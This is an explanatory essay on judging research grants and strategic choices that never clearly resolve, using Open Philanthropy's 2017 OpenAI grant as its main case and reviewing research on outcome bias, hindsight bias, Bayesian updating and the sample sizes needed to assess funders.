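# Judging research directions and strategic choices that never clearly resolve

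## Why some choices never get a clear verdict

Funders, laboratories and governments often have to choose between courses of action whose value will take years to become clear, if it ever does. A foundation decides which field of science to support, a laboratory commits to one technical approach and drops another, or a legislature adopts a rule. The facts usually don't settle whether the choice was a good one. Economists, psychologists and philanthropic organisations have still developed methods for judging such choices. Some are statistical, such as comparing scientists who narrowly won a grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. Others are careful conversations among the people who made the decision. Each method avoids only some of the difficulties, so it helps to begin with the difficulties themselves. One grant from 2017 involved nearly all of them.

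### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, published its reasoning for the grant in *OpenAI general support* (2017). The funder recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory less than two years old. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, who was to oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work jointly with one other board member.

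Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and said that the case for the grant depended on it. It reasoned that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world on a very large scale, might arrive within twenty years. If it did, organisations at the front of AI research would have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI and DeepMind looked like the two best placed, so a funder worried about AI risk had reason to get close to one of them. Plans for ten or more years ahead were unreliable, and being in a good position to react seemed worth more than any particular line of research. Open Philanthropy also said it was willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. This approach is called hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the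 hope that a few succeed enough to make up for the rest. A few months earlier, Karnofsky (2016) had acknowledged in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that a large number of judgement calls drive this kind of philanthropy.

Some of what followed is clear. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It became a public benefit corporation in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with a 26 percent stake worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). *Open Philanthropy*, a collection of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the board seat passed to Helen Toner. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Toner was not on the provisional board that came next.

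People have disagreed about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI from the start. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He saw it as an exchange of validation, in which OpenAI gained a respected ally's public backing. In reply to Remmelt's (2023) *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence and had led it to put more emphasis on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

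The harshest criticism came after Altman's return, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fowler argued that OpenAI was putting capabilities ahead of safety, and that this was predictable because companies rarely turn down huge profits. To Fowler, the board's failure to remove Altman showed how little influence over governance the grant had bought. He also thought the grant had helped OpenAI present itself as safe and had drawn people to work there. He wanted everyone who had recommended it kept away from decisions about AI safety. A commenter named Buck replied that "OpenAI is bad" does not establish that the grant was bad.

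### Many causes, a late result and an unseen alternative

Buck's reply holds even for a reader who shares Fowler's opinion of OpenAI, because much besides the grant shaped what OpenAI became. The nonprofit listed $51 million in expenses for 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), so $10 million a year was about a fifth of its spending. A little over two years after its founding, OpenAI announced that it was broadening its funding base to pay for more staff and computing power. Later decisions mattered too. One commenter on Fowler's post thought that the deal had been defensible and that losing the seat destroyed its value, which would place any mistake years after the grant.

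The defenders face the same problem. Suppose OpenAI did take up more safety work after 2017. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI partly because its leaders already seemed to share the funder's concerns, and leaders with those concerns might have started the same work without a new board member. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor affects both the choice and the result, so the two can move together without one causing the other.

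For a similar reason, OpenAI's rise to prominence is little evidence of the grant's effect. The funder looked for organisations that were already advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. This can create a selection effect, which is a difference between groups that comes from how their members were chosen. A funder that selects likely winners will have a list of successful grantees even if its money changed nothing.

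Delay also makes a clear verdict harder to reach. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews of the grant each year and a deeper one at the end of its three-year term in 2020, but most of the present argument depends on events that happened well after that. Later opinions also became outdated quickly. In July 2023 a participant in the discussion that Remmelt had started wrote that the grant seemed to have been worthwhile, because OpenAI had just promised 20 percent of its computing power to alignment over four years. By November another participant had pointed out that the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, probably a tiny fraction of what it would have by 2027.

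The outcome the funder cared about most is not yet known. Paul Christiano, who was an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. An evaluator would learn very little about the grant even from three safe years, since by his estimate they are likely anyway.

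The last obstacle, which time will not remove, is that nobody can observe what would have happened had a different choice been made. Without the $30 million, OpenAI might have gone to investors sooner, found another donor, or run fewer experiments. Open Philanthropy might have spent the money on other safety groups, and if Hoffman counted correctly, it could have more than doubled its support for them. People who argue about the grant do not always have the same alternative in mind. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, Karnofsky granted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he guessed that OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He was comparing the actual world with one that has no OpenAI, whereas judging the grant requires a comparison with one where OpenAI exists but Open Philanthropy has no seat on its board. Karnofsky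 himself said that the grant was a separate matter.

Greenblatt and another participant in the 2023 discussion, Nick Laing, tried to put numbers on the comparison. Laing worried that the grant could be strongly harmful even if it had contributed only 0.001 percent to speeding up the race to build advanced AI. Greenblatt replied that it would be an excellent trade if the race went 0.001 percent faster and OpenAI became 5 percent more focused on alignment, though he thought the real speed-up was far larger. Laing liked the argument. His instinct was that a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than the 5 percent shift would do good, but he was unsure and said a decent counterargument could change his mind.

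A little algebra shows how far this gets them. Let *s* be the speed-up in percent, and let *w* be the harm from one percentage point of speed-up, measured in units of the good that one percentage point of extra focus does. If harm and good both grow in proportion, the grant did net good when

*w* × *s* < 5.

Greenblatt's trade is good for any *w* below 5,000, and Laing's is bad for any *w* above 50. The two could agree on a weight of 500 and still not know whether the trade is good. At that weight, it goes from good to bad once the speed-up passes 0.01 percent, and no one can measure a grant's effect on an industry that precisely. Greenblatt's larger estimates do not help much. He guessed that people motivated by the long-run future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, but he also thought that most of them would have been there without the grant.

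### A weather forecast and a research agenda

Weather forecasting has none of these troubles. A forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain for tomorrow finds out tomorrow whether it rains. The rain gauge reading provides the resolution, the moment when an agreed fact settles whether a forecast or judgement was right. After a year she has 365 resolved forecasts, and anyone can check whether it rained on about seven in ten of the days when she gave a 70 percent chance. These forecasts give her a track record, a set of past judgements scored against what happened. Her forecasts also don't affect the weather, so nobody needs to work out what the weather would have been if she had forecast something else.

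Someone who chooses research agendas makes a handful of large choices in a career, and each takes years to play out. The choice also affects the results, because money and talented people go to the favoured approach and make it more likely to produce something. The neglected approach produces little, so it seems to have deserved its neglect. There is also no agreed measure of success, so two people can accept every fact about an agenda's results and still disagree about whether those results were worth having.

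Parts of such a choice do resolve. Open Philanthropy planned to check later whether OpenAI still seemed to be one of the few leading AI research groups. It clearly does, and the funder deserves credit for predicting this in 2017. But the correct forecast doesn't settle the argument about the grant. If OpenAI matters a great deal, a seat on its board was worth more than it looked, but if the grant sped up OpenAI's progress, it also did more damage than it would have at a minor lab.

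### Was it reasonable, and did it do good?

Much of the disagreement over the grant comes from confusing two questions. The first is about decision quality, meaning how good the choice was given what could be known when it was made. The second is whether the choice made things better than they would otherwise have been. Luck can make a sensible choice fail or a careless one succeed, but people tend to judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, even if bad luck was the cause. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

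One commenter under Fowler's post thought the grant was probably net negative in hindsight, though they were pretty unsure, but that it seemed great given what was knowable in 2017. Fowler thought it was so obviously bad even then that everyone involved should lose credibility. Both suspect that the grant did harm, so a finding that it did would not settle their disagreement.

Altman's dismissal shows why a decision's outcome is poor evidence about the reasoning behind it. Fowler took the board's failure to remove Altman permanently as a sign that Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had bought little. Buck pointed out that when the board fired Altman, traders on prediction markets thought it plausible that he would stay gone. If he had, hardly anyone who wanted him out would have called the board seat's influence underwhelming, yet Open Philanthropy's reasoning in 2017 would have been the same.

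A better test of decision quality ignores everything after March 2017. Laing noticed that Open Philanthropy's public case did not discuss the danger of speeding up AI development, a serious omission for an organisation worried about AI risk. The funder may have considered the danger privately, since it warned that it could not communicate its full thinking, and OpenAI staff had reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy also relied heavily on its technical advisers when it ranked OpenAI among the two leading organisations. Two of those advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which lets readers discount the advice but does not make it independent.

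Another commenter suggested testing Fowler's claim that the trouble was foreseeable by checking whether people foresaw it at the time. Hoffman did object within weeks, and his point about validation resembles Fowler's later complaint that the grant gave OpenAI a reputation for safety. But Hoffman was objecting to what the deal signalled, and he did not predict that profit would win out over safety at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit. The record from 2017 therefore supports real criticism of how Open Philanthropy reached its decision, but not Fowler's stronger claim that the choice was obviously wrong. There is too little evidence to say confidently whether the grant did good.

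### Evidence that can stand in for a verdict

When evaluators cannot get a verdict, they look for evidence that bears on part of the question. Written forecasts are the most useful evidence of decision quality, because some of them will resolve, and a person who has been right about many small matters has earned some trust on a large one, though how much is disputable. The next most useful is a document written before the result that states the reasons, the alternatives and what would count as failure.

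When outcomes take a long time to appear, evaluators tend to rely on proxies, early measures that stand in for the outcome, such as citations to a paper or a milestone reached on time. A proxy is only as useful as it is predictive of that outcome, and OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power shows how quickly an encouraging proxy can lose its value as evidence.

The best substitute for the missing counterfactual is a group of similar cases that went the other way. When a funder ranks hundreds of applicants, researchers can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. When a funder draws lots among good proposals, they can compare the winners with the losers, since only chance separates the two groups. Evaluators of public policy look for places that adopted a rule later or not at all. Without a comparison group, evaluators have to rely on the testimony of the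 people involved, given in funders' reviews of their own grants or in structured discussions after a project ends. These people know things that nobody else does, but they usually have a stake in the answer.

An evaluator of the OpenAI grant has the document and the testimony but no comparison group, because Open Philanthropy was choosing between two leading laboratories, not among hundreds of similar ones. The funder's own first follow-up question was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That is probably the right question, and most of the people who could answer it were in the boardroom.

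## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of a decision

Anyone who reviews the OpenAI grant today knows that the board dismissed Altman and that he came back, which nobody at Open Philanthropy knew in 2017. Knowing the outcome can distort a judgement in two ways. Suppose an evaluator puts a project's chance of failure at 20 percent before it starts, and the project fails. She may later remember having said 40 percent, and at those odds the project looks like a poor bet. This is hindsight bias, the belief that a known result was more foreseeable than it was. She may also remember the 20 percent correctly and still mark the decision down because the project failed, which is outcome bias. The two can occur together.

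### One operation, two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments designed to isolate outcome bias. An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision, for instance when it is a clue to what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the odds, so that the outcome gave no further evidence about the decision.

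In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions. One case concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision, from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

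Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their ending, a good ending raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Students rated the success higher in 44 percent of the comparisons, the failure higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both endings at different points in the list, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The effect is therefore probably larger for someone who sees only one ending, as real evaluators do.

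Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight thought the outcome had not influenced them, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

In a second experiment, with 41 people and a scale from −30 to 30, Baron and Hershey tested whether outcome bias arises because an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it. A death during surgery, for example, might draw attention to the risk of death and make the arguments against operating seem stronger. Subjects rated the importance of each argument. When a physician had chosen surgery, they gave more weight to the favourable arguments if the outcome was good. This did not happen when the patient had chosen surgery or when the decision was about a cancer test, but outcome bias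 appeared in all three kinds of case, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

Subjects reading the medical cases could suspect that the physician knew something more, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. Subjects rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. When he took the safe $200, subjects rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Funders face something similar when an applicant they rejected goes on to do famous work, though they rarely learn as precisely what the other choice would have brought.

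The bias does not seem to be only a matter of language, although people often call a decision "bad" when they just mean that it ended badly. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey explained that the physician who made the decision never performed the procedure, and they discarded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. A bias of 2.9 points remained on the 60-point scale. The same people predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and a good outcome raised their prediction by 3.4 points. These effects are small, but predictions of competence help determine who makes the next decision, so an error in them can affect later cases. Some of the people who thought outcomes should count treated luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

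In the last of the five experiments, the better decision maker was the one who lost. The 111 subjects were taking a course on thinking and decision making that Baron taught. They read about a fellow student who chose twice between an ordinary deck of cards, half of them red, and a mystery deck with an unknown mix. Each red card won $20 for both the student and the subject. In two of the four versions, the student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, winning both times in one version and losing both times in the other. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of a second to about two in three, so switching was a mistake after a win but correct after a loss.

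Baron and Hershey measured how much each subject would pay, or would need to be paid, to let this student make further choices for them. Of the 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

### The replication with 692 people

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. They used only the heart operation. Each participant saw one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the details correctly before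 they could rate anything.

| Study | Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The gap was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 for the same cases in the 1988 original. This comparison is rough because participants in the original saw both endings and could repeat their earlier answer, while those in the replication saw only one. Participants in the replication also had to answer whether the operation had succeeded just before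 they gave a rating, which drew their attention to the outcome. Since no group rated the decision without learning the result, the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

The larger sample also differed from the original in its views on whether outcomes should count. After participants had rated the decision, Aiyer and colleagues asked them whether they should take the outcome into account. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people answered that they should not. (The paper's discussion at one point describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, which is the reverse of its results.) The 44 still rated the decision higher when it succeeded (*d* = 0.64), but this estimate is imprecise because the group is so small.

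So the students in the 1988 study mostly broke a rule they accepted, while most people in the replication did not accept the rule. Some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Still, a funder should not assume that its trustees or the public agree that a reasonable decision can end badly. It may have to argue for that principle before asking anyone to apply it.

### Remembering the odds wrongly

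The classic experiments on hindsight bias come from Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It mentioned that the Gurkhas were few but brave, that their territory suited raiding, and that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the ending, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the passage.

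Fischhoff asked students to estimate the chances of different endings to a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory, which never happened, rose from 21 to 38 percent among students who believed it had. Fischhoff ran six such comparisons with four different events, and in all 24 cases reporting an ending raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the officers' new caution as much more relevant than did those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

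This does not yet prove a bias, because a result is information. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may sensibly conclude that mountain raiders were stronger than the passage suggested. In the second experiment, 80 new students therefore had to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still put its probability 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In a third experiment, people who knew the ending tried to guess the estimates of other students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An evaluator does something similar when she decides what a funder should have foreseen.

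People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study he did with Ruth Beyth. Shortly before Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, subjects estimated how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

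FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiments and two failures. Chen and others successfully repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a *d* of 0.60. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the later study concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on these passages about Gurkhas, but the size of Fischhoff's effects is less certain than their fame suggests.

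Fowler already knew the outcome of the OpenAI grant when he called it predictable, so his sense that it was obvious is weak evidence that people could have predicted it.

### Basketball coaches after a one-point loss

Unlike people who rate imaginary physicians, professional coaches have something at stake, and they get a result every few days. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, compares narrow wins with narrow losses to study when coaches in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, change their starting line-up. Whether a team wins or loses by one point is mostly luck, so a coach learns almost nothing about his team from the result. Price wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that teams that won or lost by one point had nearly identical records over the previous five games and the next five.

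Coaches still reacted to the result. Using more than 20,000 games, Price and his colleagues found that coaches were 17 percent more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, an article in BYU News from the researchers' university, reports a bigger gap, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. It also estimates that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, based on a model of what would have happened without them.

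The researchers also looked at free throws, which an opposing coach can barely affect. When opponents made 80 percent of their free throws instead of 70 percent, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change his starters in the next game. The effect is tiny, but it should be zero. Betting markets could not predict which team would be luckier at the line, so it is unlikely that the coaches were responding to some hidden weakness.

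Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) reported the same pattern for professional football coaches in an earlier version of the paper. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found it again in the NBA, and in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League. They add in the published version that the bias has weakened over time in some cases.

A coach who changes his line-up does not necessarily think the old one was bad. He may know he was unlucky and make a change because the people who can fire him want to see one, in which case the bias is theirs. There is some evidence that employers are biased too. In *Outcome Bias under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) studied dismissals of managers and found that outcome bias grows when performance pressure is high, mainly in cases of bad luck. A research funder would repeat the coaches' mistake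 if it renewed every programme that just reached a milestone and ended every programme that just missed. Looking at the size of the miss would help, as Platt recommends for employers, but many research results have no score.

### Attempts to correct for the two biases

Telling people to disregard the outcome is the easiest remedy, but it does very little. In Fischhoff's second experiment, this instruction reduced the effect only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Later work has similarly found that warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Baron and Hershey's students also showed outcome bias even when they meant to ignore the outcome.

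Writing down the odds beforehand works better against hindsight bias because nobody has to rely on memory. The people who misremembered their forecasts of Nixon's trips could have looked them up. But the record only helps if it covers the event that later matters. A funder may have written down the chance of a technical failure, only for the later dispute to be about a change in corporate structure. Written odds also don't prevent outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's subjects were told that the risk of death was 8 percent, and they still rated the physician's decision lower when the patient died.

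Another idea is to work out how each alternative outcome could have come about, which takes more thought than listing the alternatives. Fischhoff suggested that someone who knows the ending may find it hard to imagine a different one, much as a person who solves a maze backwards never notices the wrong turnings. His own subjects saw all four possible endings and had to give each a probability, but they still favoured the one they believed had happened, so a list alone is not enough. There is some reason to think that changing how people reason about past events helps more than warning them, though the evidence for this is more tentative. In a premortem, a team does this sort of thinking before a project starts, by imagining that the project has failed and asking why.

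Considering the decision maker's reasons first seems to reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others, who reduced the bias by drawing people's attention to a decision maker's intentions before asking them to evaluate the decision. A reviewer can do the same by reading the original grant proposal before the final report.

Hiding the outcome is the most reliable remedy, because a result the judge doesn't know can't affect their estimate of the odds or their rating of the decision. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Emerson and others in which peer reviewers read manuscripts that were identical except for their results, and favoured the version with a positive finding. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods before any results exist.

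Hiding the outcome from a reviewer also withholds any legitimate evidence it provides about the decision. It isn't possible for famous decisions, since anyone qualified to judge the OpenAI grant has already heard what happened to Altman. But most grants are not famous, so a funder could give an old proposal to a knowledgeable outsider, ask for a rating and some probability estimates, and only then share the results.

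## What one outcome or a run of outcomes can show

Suppose the outsider has rated the old proposal and the funder now tells her how the project ended. Whether she should change her rating depends on what she knew when she gave it. If she already knew everything the decision maker knew, as Baron and Hershey arranged for their subjects, the outcome should not change her rating.

Judges seldom know everything the decision maker knew. A programme officer may have talked to an applicant for three hours and written only half a page about it. If her unwritten reasons for funding the project were good, it was more likely to succeed, so a success is some evidence that they were good. When a judge knows only the outcome, Baron and Hershey think it reasonable to suspect at first that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from a bad decision. Outcomes are especially useful when decision makers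 have a motive to mislead people about what they knew.

A judge may also have the whole file but lack the expertise to weigh it. A trustee who can't follow the biochemistry in a proposal can still count how often an officer's choices work out, and that count is some evidence of the officer's skill.

Psychologists briefly disputed how far this reasoning goes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on people who judge decisions by their results for not establishing that this is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary fallacy is reasoning that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and therefore it rained. The probabilistic version would be that good decisions usually turn out well, this one turned out well, and therefore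 it was probably good. Lipshitz also argued that psychologists can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

If good decisions succeed more often than poor ones, a success makes it more likely that the decision was good, and the size of the change can be calculated. But a success isn't enough to infer that the decision was good if poor decisions succeed just as often, or if good decisions are very rare.

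### One success and one failure

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Write *G* for a good choice and *S* for a success, and let P(*G* | *S*) be the probability that the choice was good, given that it succeeded. Then

P(*G* | *S*) = P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*S* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*S* | not *G*) P(not *G*)].

Suppose a good choice succeeds 30 percent of the time and a poor one 10 percent, and the judge thinks beforehand that the two are equally likely. After a success, the probability that the choice was good is

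0.30 × 0.5 / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.75.

After a failure it is

0.70 × 0.5 / (0.70 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44.

Most choices fail whether they are good or poor, so the judge learns much more from a success than from a failure. A success multiplies the odds that the choice was good by 3, while a failure multiplies them by 7/9, so it takes more than four failures to cancel one success. If an officer's choices are either all good or all poor and the failures have no common cause, ten failures in a row would lower the judge's probability that the choices are good from 50 percent to about 7.5 percent.

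How much a failure shows also depends on how confident the judge was beforehand. A judge who was 90 percent sure that a choice was good is still 87.5 percent sure after it fails, and one who was 10 percent sure drops to 8 percent. The people who argue about the OpenAI grant have roughly this kind of difference in starting views, but they also disagree about whether the grant failed. A judge who was already certain that the choice was good stays at 100 percent whatever happens.

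In a field where nearly everything fails, a failure provides almost no evidence about whether a choice was good. If good choices succeed 3 percent of the time and poor ones 1 percent, a success raises the probability that a choice was good from 50 to 75 percent, but a failure lowers it only to 49.5 percent.

### How many grants it takes

A long record should tell a judge more than a single grant. Suppose she wants to know whether one funder picks better projects than another, and she marks every grant as a success or a failure. Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of grants *n* she needs from each funder:

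*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two funders' true success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, so if the funders were equally good, she would wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so she would detect a real difference of the assumed size 80 percent of the time. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so detecting a small difference requires a very large sample.

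To convert a number of grants into years, she needs to know how many grants are made each year. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports more than 6,000 grants since its founding and 14 funds in different areas. Spread evenly over the twelve years since 2014, that is about 500 grants a year, or 36 per fund. The rate per fund matters here because a record pooled across areas would reflect the difficulty of each area as well as anyone's judgement.

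| True success rates | Grants needed from each funder | Years at 36 grants a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 | under 2 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 5 to 6 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | 19 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 64 |

A funder that raised its success rate from 10 to 15 percent would do 50 percent more good, but it would have to make grants for nineteen years to show the improvement. If each grant then needs ten years to show results, anyone judging the funder would wait almost three decades for an answer. By then, the people who chose the first projects would probably have left.

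Even these numbers are too low if she can't reliably tell a success from a failure, or if the grants don't succeed or fail independently, because the formula assumes both. If she mislabels one in ten successes and one in ten failures, success rates of 10 and 20 percent look like 18 and 26 percent, and she needs about 420 grants from each funder instead of 200. The grants may not be independent either, since a fund may have made ten that all depend on the same technology. If results within each group of ten have even a weak correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.9. And no number of grants will help if one funder attracts better applicants, since the difference in success rates would then be a selection effect.

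### When a few successes make up most of the total

Counting successes treats them all as equal, which is inaccurate when a few are worth far more than the rest. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so the funder regards them as equally promising.

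They are not equally easy to judge afterwards. If a funder makes ten grants of the risky kind, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them achieves anything. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average benefit to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. When a grant succeeds with probability *p* and all successes are the same size, she needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 / 0.20)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

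grants. For a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, that is about 860. For a 1 percent chance of preventing 50,000, which has the same average, it is about 9,500.

With fewer grants, luck decides many comparisons. Suppose two funders make 100 grants each, one with a 1 percent chance of a huge success on each grant and the other with a 2 percent chance. The second is twice as good, but about 39 percent of the time it will have no more successes than the first.

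Real successes also vary in size, and the largest can outweigh everything else in the record. Coefficient Giving's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which it says started the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield farming that many people credit with saving about a billion lives. An evaluator who gave the foundation a tenth of the credit instead of all of it would count about 100 million lives saved instead of a billion. Hundreds of ordinary grants would hardly matter beside that one judgement, so even with a larger sample she would still have to estimate what would have happened without the foundation.

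### The argument over hits-based giving

There is still a good case for funding projects that will probably fail. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was open to work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough, and that it suspected much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. Ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably already have funding, so the neglected ones tend to look odd or uncertain. Philanthropists are also freer than governments or companies to back them, since they don't answer to voters or shareholders. Katharine McCormick paid for research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment shunned it.

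One of Coefficient Giving's successes is its support for David Baker's laboratory. The funding began in 2017, when the laboratory wanted to use machine learning to design proteins and had struggled to get sustained funding for the idea. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The funder also lists disappointments, which it regards as "part of the cost". Its work on gene drives, a genetic technology for fighting malaria, has not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness funding its grantees argued for was never authorised.

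A funder could say that about any failure, and the complaint is older than Open Philanthropy. *Here's to fear of failure*, a 2007 blog post by GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, argued that high-risk funding is the easy option. It said that people who fund what might work don't have to interpret data, can follow personal relationships, and need not be ashamed when a project fails, because it was always a risk. GiveWell accepted that somebody should fund new ideas, but thought foundations did almost nothing else.

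In the comments, Carl Shulman suggested evaluating projects afterwards and firing programme officers who don't get enough hits. The post's author replied that the sample was too small and the issues too complex. Shulman answered that this depends on how many grants an officer makes and what success rate the officer promised, such as one in three or one in ten. For example, an officer who really succeeds one time in three would have ten failures in a row less than 2 percent of the time, while one who succeeds one time in ten would have them 35 percent of the time.

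Shulman added that he would expect to lose his own job if fewer than 20 percent of his major initiatives produced large, measurable results. Under this rule, if each officer had ten initiatives, about 15 percent of officers whose true success rate is 30 percent would lose their jobs, and about 26 percent of those whose rate is only 10 percent would keep theirs. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative, and Shulman thought softer evidence about staff was worse because political skill and personal ties contaminate it. The problem is more serious for a funder that delegates its choices to trusted people because, as Open Philanthropy put it, "everything comes down to picking the right people".

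In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports speculative work on humanity's long-run prospects, approved $100,000 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. *Review of Past Grants*, a forum post written almost two years later, found no sign online that anyone was making the game. The grant's main evaluator agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again, but excused the result as the default outcome for almost any early-stage project of the kind.

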